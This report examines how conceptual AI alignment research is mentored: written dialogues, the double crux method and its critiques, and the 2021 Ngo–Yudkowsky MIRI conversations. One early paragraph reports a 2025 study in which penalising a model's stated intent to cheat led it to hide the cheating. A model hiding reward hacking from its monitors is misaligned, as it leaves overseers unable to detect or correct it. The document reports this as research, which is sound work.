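# Written Dialogues and Double Crux in Mentoring Conceptual Alignment Research

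## Conceptual alignment research and why its feedback comes through conversation

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model and measuring what it does. Conceptual alignment research is the part that relies mainly on argument, definition and thought experiment, with few or no experiments to check it. Its researchers ask what it would mean for a system to be safe, how systems that don't exist yet might go wrong, and whether a proposed safeguard would still work in cases its inventor didn't consider.

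Newcomers learn conceptual alignment research largely from more experienced researchers. They share drafts, argue in comment threads and meet a mentor once a week, and occasionally someone publishes a whole exchange as a dialogue. Some pairs try double crux, a procedure for finding one belief that would change each person's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. Conceptual researchers use these methods, which seem less direct than running a test, because of the kind of questions they ask.

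### A question without a test

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a series of chat logs in which researchers debated questions such as whether an AI system could be extremely good at science without pursuing goals in the world. Richard Ngo expected fairly narrow systems to outdo humans at many types of scientific research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that an AI strong enough to protect the world from other AI systems would need a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output", and that such a process is very dangerous by default.

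It is hard to say what experiment would settle that argument. A system that did brilliant science and showed no sign of wider goals would be evidence for Ngo, but someone on Yudkowsky's side could answer that the system was too weak to count, or that its goals did not show up in the tests. The two sides might also disagree about what "pursuing a goal" means.

Much of the work is what researchers call deconfusion, which means turning a vague or contradictory set of intuitions into a question clear enough to work on. Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, describe one method. A researcher takes an intuition that something is possible and another that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the two no longer conflict. Their example is inferring a person's preferences from behaviour. Impossibility theorems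 seem to rule this out, yet anyone who watches another person at a task usually gets a good idea of what that person wants.

Unlike conceptual claims, empirical claims can be refuted by experiment, without anyone having to win an argument. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall that physicists held this belief without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and special relativity in 1905. Some alignment claims can also be tested by experiment. In 2025, Baker and colleagues tried to stop a model from cheating on its tasks by penalising it whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The approach was plausible, but the training hid the cheating instead of removing it.

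The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), takes that experiment as an example of "empirical alignment research" and distinguishes it from conceptual research by how people check the work. In some fields, they check whether a number went up. In normal science, they use experiments or the formal methods of mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include the early proposals for supervising AI by having two systems debate each other, and the attempts to define agency formally. The distinction doesn't depend on how much conceptual skill the work takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because physicists could test its predictions.

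A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that Carlsmith had missed how much normal science also depends on conceptual progress. That seems right, but the distinction still holds, because a biologist with a confused concept will often find out when an experiment gives a strange result.

### What a junior has to learn

In this report, the junior is the less established researcher in an exchange and the senior is the more established one, whatever their ages or titles. The junior mostly needs research judgment from the senior, which is the ability to tell which problems, arguments and approaches are worth pursuing.

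Part of this is seeing exactly where an argument fails. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects short arguments and critiques of them, with expert scores for the critiques from 0 to 1. One argument is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since that premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because if all of her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

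Both critics had noticed that something was off, and both could have been following the same sound advice to look for a hidden "ought" in the premises. But that advice doesn't specify which premise to pick. Picking the right one takes research judgment, which is called tacit roughly because people who have it can show it on a case more easily than they can write it down as a rule.

Choosing a problem is worse, because the junior may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. Chi Nguyen, who had often felt confused about how to do conceptual research, asked Caspar Oesterheld how he had done his and wrote up the answer in *How to do conceptual research* (2024). Over two years, Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months full-time thinking about a bargaining problem between two factions with access to powerful AI. Much of that time went to narrow side projects, such as modelling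 how moral advocacy in China might affect the bargaining problems that would actually arise. He thought these projects were important at the time, though he may already have had a hunch that he wouldn't think so ten years later. A junior researcher also has to learn when to trust such a hunch and drop a project, without a failed experiment to force the decision.

Experimenters need judgment too. *How I think about my research process*, a guide for people who study the insides of neural networks, lists knowing which anomalies to pursue as part of "research taste". But an experimenter who pursues a boring anomaly usually gets a boring result and learns from it.

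### Where juniors meet seniors

LessWrong is a public site where people have long discussed reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for alignment researchers. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where a wider public can comment. Much conceptual alignment research is published as posts on these two sites, and commenters do some of the reviewing that referees do for a journal.

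MIRI was for years the organisation most closely associated with the theoretical side of the field. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is, but in 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus. By 2026, according to its *Research* page, it aimed to halt the development of increasingly general AI models. Its updates that autumn were mostly policy memos and public outreach, so a junior researcher who wants a mentor in agent foundations now has to look elsewhere.

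MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established mentors. Its autumn 2026 round ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London and ended on 4 December. Fellows could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, messages in between, and help from a research manager. MATS counts 527 alumni and more than 100 mentors, but only one of its seven tracks is theoretical. For that track, MATS asks for "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results" and warns that the results tend to take longer. Fellows in its agent foundations stream have, by default, an hour alone with the mentor each week and a two-hour group meeting.

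### The argument for conversation

The case for making an hour of talk the main instrument is that experiments that could correct a conceptual researcher are scarce or come late, but mistakes often show in the reasoning itself before anyone has acted on the conclusion. Experienced people see those mistakes sooner than beginners do, so a junior who shows them their reasoning should learn faster than one who waits for events to reveal the mistakes.

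The scarcity of experiments is the best supported part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as performance on honesty tests, and then have to judge what the results imply. Carlsmith observes that stronger models have let people test some ideas about deception and oversight that were once pure theory. But these tests come too late to help a researcher who needs to know whether an idea is sound while writing about it.

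Cooper and colleagues have tried to check the claim that mistakes show in the reasoning. They start from the thesis that people can judge an argument with less controversy than its conclusion, especially when they see the argument in context. To test their ratings, four people independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing where they differed. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

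Before the discussion, each rater's average distance from the eventual group average was between 0.081 and 0.127, on a measure where 0 means identical ratings. Afterwards, it was between 0.058 and 0.069. The raters narrowed nearly all of their large disagreements to a gap of 0.3 or less, and three stayed large. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Any group that talks for eight hours will probably converge somewhat, whatever its instructions, and these raters were a small circle that included the dataset's creators. Even so, this is decent evidence that careful people can find the same flaw in an argument without first agreeing about the larger question.

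The raters' most persistent disagreements were about what a text meant, such as what its author was concluding, or whether a vague critique was making a good point or only came close to one. Often the raters had only the text to go on, whereas in a conversation the senior researcher can ask the author what they meant.

Conversation can also bring out reasoning that nobody has written down. The LessWrong dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* came about because a grant evaluator wanted to understand the plans of a well-known alignment researcher who had written little about his current direction.

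### Has anyone tested the senior?

There is much less evidence that experienced people see mistakes sooner. Cooper and colleagues compared experts with one another and with AI models, but not with beginners. Some people do attest to the value of experience, such as Thomas Kwa, who came away from a year on a junior team mentored by Nate Soares convinced that general research experience "is a real thing". But the argument also requires the senior's judgment to have been corrected at times, and the senior developed that judgment under the same scarcity of experiments that sends the junior to them for feedback. Unlike a chess teacher, who has been corrected by losing many games, a senior conceptual researcher may have held a mistaken view for fifteen years without anything revealing it.

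Carlsmith calls humanity's record of evaluating conceptual research "pretty weak", pointing to long-lasting disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. He notes that anyone who proposes to match the best human experts at alignment research has to say who decides which experts are best. He cites Yudkowsky, who complained that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and still could not tell who was right, even though both men were honest. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith still thinks that alignment may require a lot of conceptual research.

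Bowkis and colleagues go further, describing a class of research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is "systematically flawed". Asking more people can reduce random error, but it does not remove a bias they share. One of their examples is deciding which research directions to pursue. Physicists had a similar problem with the aether, and later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on such a correction, because the first sign of an over-optimistic safety judgment might be the release of a dangerous system.

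The newest numbers come from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which scores AI models partly on how closely their ratings of arguments match those of human experts, using an enlarged dataset of 1,461 arguments. That part of the score is a correlation multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. The index's creators estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would reach only about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. On the whole index, which adds tests of consistency and decision theory, the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91, and scores had been climbing steadily since late 2024. A junior researcher may soon be able to get a verdict much like these experts' from a model at any hour, but it would still be measured against the experts, with no outside check on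 whether they are right.

Seniors can still be useful critics. Carlsmith thinks that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which objections are forceful but much less on the large questions, and the rating experiment also suggests this. A junior therefore has fairly good grounds to listen when a senior says that a step in an argument does not follow, but weaker grounds when the senior says that the whole problem is not worth working on. MIRI's history is a reason for caution about the second kind of judgment. The organization made agent foundations its focus in 2013, but according to a comment under the June 2024 newsletter from MIRI (2024), the leadership no longer had enough hope in that work to keep supporting it. The change may well have been wise, but no experiment had settled either decision.

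The junior often hears both sorts of verdict in the same tone, from a person who may also write their reference or approve their grant. The difference between the two people in reputation, authority or control over opportunities is the status gap. A junior can adopt a senior's view because of who holds it, or keep quiet about a doubt, whereas an interferometer's reading doesn't depend on the status of the person taking it. Even the raters in the 2025 experiment, colleagues with no grant at stake, were explicitly told not to give way merely because others disagreed.

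Weekly meetings, published dialogues and comment threads handle feedback differently. They can be compared by how much of the reasoning becomes visible (the steps or only the conclusion), what participants correct (a slip in logic, a misreading or the choice of problem), whether the correction comes within minutes or after a year's work, and what the junior leaves unsaid. The last of these is the hardest to judge from a transcript, which records only what people were willing to say, so the evidence has to come mainly from what juniors report afterwards.

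## Double crux: the procedure and where it fails

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's mind about the question in dispute. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. The procedure for finding one is also called double crux. Once the two people have found one, they can set aside the original question and investigate the crux, which is ideally more concrete and easier to check.

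The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Duncan Sabien, then on its staff, published the standard write-up, *Double Crux*, on LessWrong in late 2016. He admitted that the search for cruxes still involved "some form of magic" that CFAR hadn't pinned down. CFAR's instructors taught the method with an hour-long lecture and several exercises, so people who learn it from the post miss much of the course.

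### The steps

The two people start by finding something they disagree about. One may say yes and the other no, or they may differ only in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. Then they make the disagreement concrete by defining their terms and choosing a test case. For example, Sabien would rather discuss whether someone should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday than whether that person should be more outgoing.

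Next, each person lists their own cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's, and they compare the lists. Sabien's running example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One person might favour uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, while the other thinks uniforms don't have this effect. If each would change sides on uniforms after changing their mind about this effect, they have a double crux.

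Before investigating the facts, the pair check that the crux is real. Each imagines it settled one way and then the other, and watches for hesitation. If someone imagines that uniforms do nothing to reduce class distinctions and still wants uniforms, they have some other reason for wanting them. The pair then repeat the process, looking for a crux beneath the first, until they reach something they can research or test.

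Sabien counts finding the crux as a success even if nobody ever checks it, because the two people then agree on what depends on what. In conceptual research that may be the best result available, since there is often no experiment that could settle the crux.

He also lists four preconditions. Both people must be able to consider that they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume good faith, meaning that the other person has reasons for their view and isn't just stupid or malicious. They must believe that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. And they need some curiosity, at least about how the other person sees the matter.

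A commenter under the post thought that Sabien's example failed the third condition, because whether students "should" wear uniforms depends on what "should" means. Sabien largely agreed and advised people to ask which of several meanings the speaker has in mind. The same ambiguity arises when a mentor tells a junior researcher "you should drop this project." The mentor might mean that the idea is false, that it is true but useless, or that the junior is unlikely to finish the project, and each meaning has different cruxes.

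### Finding one's own cruxes

Double crux works only if people can say what would change their minds, which is harder than it sounds. CFAR eventually added a separate class on this skill, developed mainly by the instructor Eli Tyre, and taught it before double crux. Sabien calls that class a prerequisite in the *Double Crux* chapter of CFAR's participant handbook, which has the same title as the post.

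Tyre's *a taxonomy of cruxes* describes two ways to look for a crux. A person can ask why they hold the belief and then check whether the answer is a crux. Someone who dislikes uniforms may find that they fear conformity squashes creativity, and that they would stop objecting if it didn't. Or a person can ask what they might observe that would change their mind. In one of Tyre's training sessions, a participant who thought that advertising destroys value said he would reconsider if beer commercials turned out not to destroy value. He was surest about beer commercials, so if he was wrong about them he would have had to give up the general claim, even though they weren't the reason he believed it.

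The first question is probably more useful to a mentor in conceptual research, because it brings out the reasoning, and the second often has no answer when there is little to observe. But a well-chosen thought experiment can serve the same purpose as the beer commercial.

Raymond Arnold's *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* (2017) lists many skills that people need before trying double crux, including learning another person's jargon without getting frustrated, asking questions that help them find their crux, and having practice in thinking about causes.

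A rationality meetup in Chicago tried double crux using only the write-up and reported the results in the comments. People paired off at blackboards for about 15 minutes. Some disagreements disappeared once the pair clarified a minor point of wording. One participant lost every factual argument on which he thought his view of cryonics rested, but still had some doubt. Another changed his mind about public schools, but when asked why, he couldn't give an argument that he himself found convincing. The group had mostly skipped the step of checking that the cruxes were real, which might have caught both problems.

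### An example with numbers

Suppose a junior and a senior disagree about claim A, that people could safely supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate each other. The junior gives A 70% and the senior gives it 20%. After some discussion they arrive at claim B, that a human judge can usually tell which debater is lying. Both would give A 80% if B were true and 10% if B were false.

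Those figures fix what each of them must think about B. A person's confidence in A is an average of the two conditional figures, weighted by how likely that person thinks B is:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B))

For the junior, 0.70 = 0.80 × P(B) + 0.10 × (1 − P(B)), which gives P(B) = 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 86%. For the senior, the same equation with 0.20 on the left gives 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%. They agree on how A depends on B, so they disagree about A only because they disagree about B. Once they learn whether B is true, they will assign A the same probability, 0.80 if B is true and 0.10 if it is false.

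Suppose only the senior's conditional figures for A change, to 25% if B is true and 15% if B is false. The senior might expect the two debaters to collude, in which case a sharp-eyed judge wouldn't help much. The senior still gives A 20%, which now implies 50% for B.

| | Junior on A | Senior on A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before settling B | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Shared crux, B true | 80% | 80% | 0 |
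| Shared crux, B false | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Junior's crux only, B true | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Junior's crux only, B false | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

B is now a crux only for the junior, since settling it moves the senior by just five points either way. If B is true, they end up further apart than they began. If it is false, they end up close together, but only because the junior has come down by 60 points.

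The two conversations could look much alike, because in both the junior and the senior disagree about B, and B is obviously relevant. They can tell the cases apart only if the senior gives both conditional figures, and asking for them takes about a minute.

Sabien's post states the relation more strictly, as "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". One commenter objected that this makes B equivalent to A, so finding B explains nothing. The objection mostly goes away with figures like 80% and 10%, because B can then be a separate claim that is easier to check and on which belief in A mostly depends.

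### Many reasons, no single crux

*Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017), the most thorough critique of the method, argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because beliefs on those topics usually rest on many considerations and would survive the loss of any one of them. A comment on the LessWrong post *Death by a Single Cut* gives an example. Someone believes that their friend Albert has converted to Christianity because Albert told them so and because Beth says he told her too. Neither piece of evidence is a crux. If the conversation with Albert turned out to have been a vivid dream, Beth's report would still make the conversion probable.

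Lewis also proposed checking whether a person is more confident of a belief than of its crux. That would be inconsistent if they really would give up the belief on losing the crux. For example, someone might be 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad and name a recession as their crux, but think a recession only 60% likely. They see a 40% chance of no recession, so they should be at most 60% sure that the tax rise would be bad. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would fail this test. The rule is looser if losing the crux would only lower confidence to, say, 10%, but a mentor can still use it to notice when a junior has called a strong reason a crux.

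Tyre has two replies. The simpler one is that two beliefs can form a crux together even if neither is one alone. In Tyre's experience, cruxes made of two beliefs are common, and cruxes made of three are less so. A person who says that ten separate things would all have to change has probably missed something that connects them.

In the other reply, posted in the discussion under Lewis's essay, Tyre explains what that something might be. A person has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If they discovered that they were standing on the moon, all those reasons would stop mattering at once, though none would have been refuted. Similarly, a senior's ten doubts about a proposal might all depend on the assumption that AI systems will become powerful very suddenly, and a junior could spend months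 answering the doubts one at a time without discovering that assumption.

Tyre is right that such cases exist, but CFAR's own figures for how often they come up have fallen over the years. In 2017 Sabien told Lewis that he would lean towards dropping the method if people could find double cruxes in only 10 to 25% of disagreements, and that a figure below 10% would confuse him. Workshop participants had reported finding one about half the time. But in a later exchange under Sabien's handbook chapter, someone answering for CFAR guessed that a belief has one dominant crux perhaps a third of the time. Another commenter calculated that if two people's beliefs are independent, both will have such a crux in about one disagreement in ten. The two cruxes also have to match, so a double crux should turn up perhaps 5% of the time. The CFAR respondent said that this sounded about right, and that the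 organisation had moved towards teaching "the spirit of double crux" instead.

The workshop figure and the later guess don't measure quite the same thing, since people at a workshop can pick disagreements that suit the exercise. Still, the drop from half to a twentieth suggests that many of the reported double cruxes were something weaker.

Lewis recommended copying what good philosophers do. Each person offers the considerations that most influence their view, and together they rank these by how much a change of mind on each would shift either person's confidence. They discuss them in that order, moving on when a topic stops being productive, and nobody expects to settle the whole question. This seems to fit research mentoring better than a search for one shared crux, and it keeps the most useful part of double crux, which is asking what would change someone's mind.

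### When the frameworks differ

Another commenter under Sabien's post asked what happens when two people also disagree about what counts as evidence. Each crux then leads to a deeper one, until they are arguing about how anyone knows anything. Nobody who replied could name a method that reliably settles such disputes. One person suggested asking what led each of them to their view before they had any theory of knowledge to defend it.

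A commenter called clone of saturn made a broader version of the complaint in a discussion where Raymond Arnold had reduced the method to four steps. The commenter argued that disagreements between reasonable people are nearly always too easy or too hard for double crux. The easy ones can be settled by looking up a fact, such as the longitude of Tokyo. The hard ones involve different values, and people may settle on a crux that looks relevant but has no connection to their real reasons. They might agree, for example, that spanking is bad if it correlates with lower lifetime earnings. Sabien had earlier offered some everyday cases, including two housemates who keep clashing over the cleanliness of their common spaces and could each say when they would accept the other's view of the mess. Clone of saturn thought that these cases also depended on values.

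Many disputes in conceptual research are of the hard kind, including, in part, the one between Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021. Much of the work in these disputes is in the second step, making the question concrete. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre estimates that about half of all disagreements disappear at that step. He also says there that he doesn't endorse the published algorithm as the way to steer a conversation.

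A group of friends tried double crux on the question "is there objective moral truth?" and spent 45 minutes to an hour of their roughly 90-minute session on what the phrase meant. They eventually agreed that if people collectively will probably change their definition of what is moral, then there is no objective moral truth. But this crux assumed that people collectively determine what is moral, which a philosopher who believes in objective moral truth would reject. The friends could agree on the crux because they shared the assumption, and two alignment researchers from the same circle could also agree on a crux that rests on an assumption they share.

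### Is it only the wish to win?

People who try double crux often like it even when they don't find one. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, Constantin (2017) described trying it with a friend who thought Constantin's essay had undervalued the intellectual side of their community. Constantin considered the technique much better than a debate, because they were working out where they differed instead of testing whose opinion was stronger. Lewis struggled to find a double crux in her account. Much of the conversation was about whether the friend's intellectual project was making progress, and it wasn't clear that an answer would have changed the friend's view of the community.

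So the benefit may come from something else. One commenter under Sabien's post suggested that the method works mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win. Another replied that a crux also keeps the conversation specific and makes it harder for someone who loses a point to call it a side issue. Sabien thought both were right. Lewis went further and argued that people who already have the humility and good faith that Sabien requires would do just as well without the procedure.

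A controlled trial could separate these explanations, but none seems to exist. Sabien writes in the handbook that the method "has yet to receive formal study". The nearest thing is a workshop comparison he described in his exchange with Lewis. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But Sabien said this might be because nobody had told the second group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions.

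The comparison is weak evidence that dropping the wish to win isn't the only thing that helps, since both groups had been told to drop it. It is no evidence that looking for a shared crux helps. The people who ran the comparison had developed the method themselves, and Sabien gave no numbers.

Other evidence comes from the reports of CFAR's alumni, who numbered about a thousand by 2017. Sabien took their satisfaction seriously, but clone of saturn observed that homeopathy also has many satisfied customers. People who paid to attend a workshop and enjoyed the company are poor judges of whether one technique taught there did anything. Forecasting researchers have since used a different procedure to measure how much of a disagreement about AI is explained by particular cruxes.

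### When one of the two is the mentor

Sabien's instructions are written for equals. Both people search their own beliefs and say what would change their minds, and neither loses anything by doing so. A junior who does this points out the weakest parts of an argument to a mentor who may later assess the junior. Sabien observes that people in ordinary debates hide the structure of their beliefs so that their opponents won't know where to attack, and he says double crux partners need to feel emotionally and socially safe with each other. A junior may not feel that safe even with a mentor they like and trust.

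The status gap got little attention in the original discussion. One commenter listed a difference in power, such as with the police, among the situations where disagreeing may be a bad idea. A sharper challenge came later, under the handbook chapter. A charismatic, high-status teacher might try to help someone find the crux of a belief that has none. If both are eager for the technique to work, they might make up a crux, which the student comes to believe in and the teacher records as a success. The respondent for CFAR called this plausible, but said that the estimate of a third was meant to allow for it, partly by checking later whether people had really changed their minds.

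A mentor can produce the same effect without teaching anything. In the first numerical example, the junior put B at 86% and the senior put it at 14%. Suppose the junior hears the senior's figure and, out of respect, moves halfway, to 50%. The junior's confidence in A then falls from 70% to 45%. Double crux appears to have halved the disagreement, though neither person has given the other an argument. Some movement may be reasonable if the senior has a good record on such questions. But the junior is deferring, or adopting a view because someone else holds it, and has learned nothing about how to judge the next claim like B.

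The one-sided crux is a more practical danger. A junior who believes that B is what divides them may spend a month on it, come back with a good argument that judges can catch the liar, and find that the senior has moved from 20% to 25%. The senior could have prevented this by saying at the start that B wouldn't change their mind. Sabien thinks it is valuable when people say this and point to what would change their mind. A senior risks little by saying it, but a junior who tells a mentor that ten minutes of careful argument were irrelevant is taking a social risk.

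The senior can reduce the imbalance by being the first to expose their reasoning and show how someone could prove them wrong. Sabien advises people to model what they want from a partner in this way, especially in what he calls the weak version, where only one person knows the method and is trying to improve the conversation alone. That person should sincerely ask "What do you see that I don't?", because people can tell when someone is feigning good faith in order to expose them. When a mentor asks this question, it can easily sound like a test.

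Some of what a senior knows can't be expressed as a crux. Dan, a commenter from CFAR, expected double crux to work best in cases like two co-founders deciding whether to put most of their effort into improving their product. They are going to act on the answer, each is among the other's best sources of information, and neither has arrived with a detailed model of their own reasoning. When a junior chooses a project with a mentor, the first two conditions hold, but the third often doesn't. A senior who has argued about the question for ten years may already have a detailed model, and then the junior would do better to ask for an explanation. In other cases, the senior's doubt comes from having watched twenty similar projects stall. That belief has many weak supports, so an honest answer to "what would change your mind?" might be "nothing you could do this month". That answer is still worth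 hearing, and it is better than a made-up crux that sends the junior off to work on the wrong thing.

Sometimes neither participant knows enough about the subject for double crux to be worth using. One reader of the handbook chapter described a dispute among people practising the method that was, in effect, about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. None of them had studied medicine, and they kept looking for a testable crux among their existing beliefs when they should have read a textbook.

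Sabien mentions a three-person variant that might suit a mentoring pair, though nobody seems to have tested it in mentoring. Whoever is least active at a given moment listens for where the other two are talking past each other and translates between them. A research manager or a second junior could take that role, and could ask the senior for the two conditional figures when the junior would rather not.

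## The 2021 conversations between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, took on much the same translating role in September 2021. MIRI had set up channels on the chat service Discord so that researchers who disagreed about the difficulty of alignment could debate it, and Soares moderated the first exchanges, between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. More people joined as the conversations continued into November, including Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, and Paul Christiano, who argued with Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress. The series is now called the 2021 MIRI Conversations.

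The published text is close to what people typed. According to the opening note of the first log between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages next to the ones they answered, and removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited. They kept the timestamps, so readers can see how long a misunderstanding lasted. The blog Astral Codex Ten remarked that prominent AI safety researchers rarely release discussions like these.

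Ngo was then on the Futures team at OpenAI. He had previously been a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team and had spent a year on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He wasn't Yudkowsky's student, and Yudkowsky had no say over his job. They were debating as professionals, so readers can learn from the logs how two experienced researchers reason when someone pushes back, but not how a mentor treats a beginner.

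There was still a status gap. Yudkowsky had been arguing about AI in public since at least 2008, most of the ideas under discussion were his, and the moderator was his colleague. Ngo spent much of the first three sessions asking about Yudkowsky's views, and on 14 September he said he would rather keep doing so than make specific claims of his own. The hours were also worse for Ngo. The sessions began in Yudkowsky's late morning, and the first ended after 11:30 at night Ngo's time.

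### Theorem-proving as a simpler case

On 5 September, Ngo began by agreeing that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work. Yudkowsky replied that when people think alignment is easy, they usually have a plan with a step that is harder than they realise, so he tends to look for that step. Ngo said he had no particular plan and was uncertain how hard the problem would be.

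Yudkowsky then said he expected that three months to two years after someone first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so many groups would have it that one of them would destroy the world. To prevent this, the first group to build it would have to use it for what he called a pivotal act, meaning something powerful enough to stop the others. His usual example was building microscopic machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used this example to show how powerful the act would have to be, and wasn't proposing to do it.

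Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, having the AI "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He argued that anyone who could do that safely could do something easier first. Ngo replied within two minutes of making the suggestion, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

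Ngo was telling Yudkowsky where his own optimism was open to attack, as double crux requires. Yudkowsky's objection is also typical of how he reasons in these logs. He asks what a mind would have to think about to do a job, and pays little attention to what people call the job. When Ngo said that alignment research meant "solving intellectual problems" rather than achieving outcomes in the world, Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, regardless of the comments in its code.

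Ngo repeated that he could imagine an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large goals and being able to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He argued that the two tasks have so much in common that training a system to do one also teaches it the other, even if no one wants it to.

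Ngo then looked for the clearest case in which the analogy might fail. He asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. An AI that proves theorems has little need to know about people, and a computer can check its proofs. Ngo also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without seeming very agentic.

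Yudkowsky first objected that Ngo's estimates were biased in a predictable direction, because someone who doesn't know what theorem-proving requires will imagine that it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo later answered that ignorance also biases people in the opposite direction, because those who don't know how different abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking creature could both see and hear.

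Yudkowsky also conceded that it might be possible to save the world with a "shallow" system, one that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns and never understood mathematics as deeply as people do, if all it had to do was prove a theorem. His example was aliens who promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He said he would drop everything else to work on any real pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, but he couldn't think of one.

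Ngo and Yudkowsky had begun by asking whether a very capable AI could be harmless. Yudkowsky now allowed that it perhaps could in mathematics, so the remaining dispute was whether a harmless AI could do anything that would save the world. Discussing the simpler case of mathematics had exposed this in under an hour, though Ngo had hoped for evidence about science in general.

### Soares proposes a crux

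After a break, Soares suggested that they were close to a crux, which was whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would by default use its outputs to steer the future, unless people did serious technical work to prevent it. Ngo said this was a crux for him if the act was alignment research, and perhaps for some other acts, but not for all of them. Yudkowsky didn't say whether it was a crux for him. Soares had asked them not to get sidetracked by answering, but as a result they hadn't established a double crux.

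Ngo then asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could do it "in a non-straw way". He couldn't see why Ngo thought that proving theorems would tell them much about alignment research. Ngo explained that he regarded alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and had started with theorems because they were a more clear-cut case. They had been talking about theorems for most of the session before Yudkowsky admitted that he was missing something, and Ngo's explanation then took two minutes.

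Yudkowsky in turn asked Ngo to predict why he would consider scientific problems "significantly thornier" than theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky called that one factor. Ngo's second guess was that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted this but described the factor as the AI modelling the world at all, since it has to invent hypotheses about it. He added a third factor, which was that designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses, which is already a kind of planning.

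Ngo replied that modelling the world is "a very continuous variable", ranging from physics equations that are barely different from mathematics to people running around in bodies. He later said the same about having causal effects on the world, since a scientist needs far fewer of them than a chief executive. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery required to do any of it. He said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking for a hundred million. Much of their disagreement arises because Ngo tends to ask how much of a property a system has, while Yudkowsky asks what the system must contain to have it.

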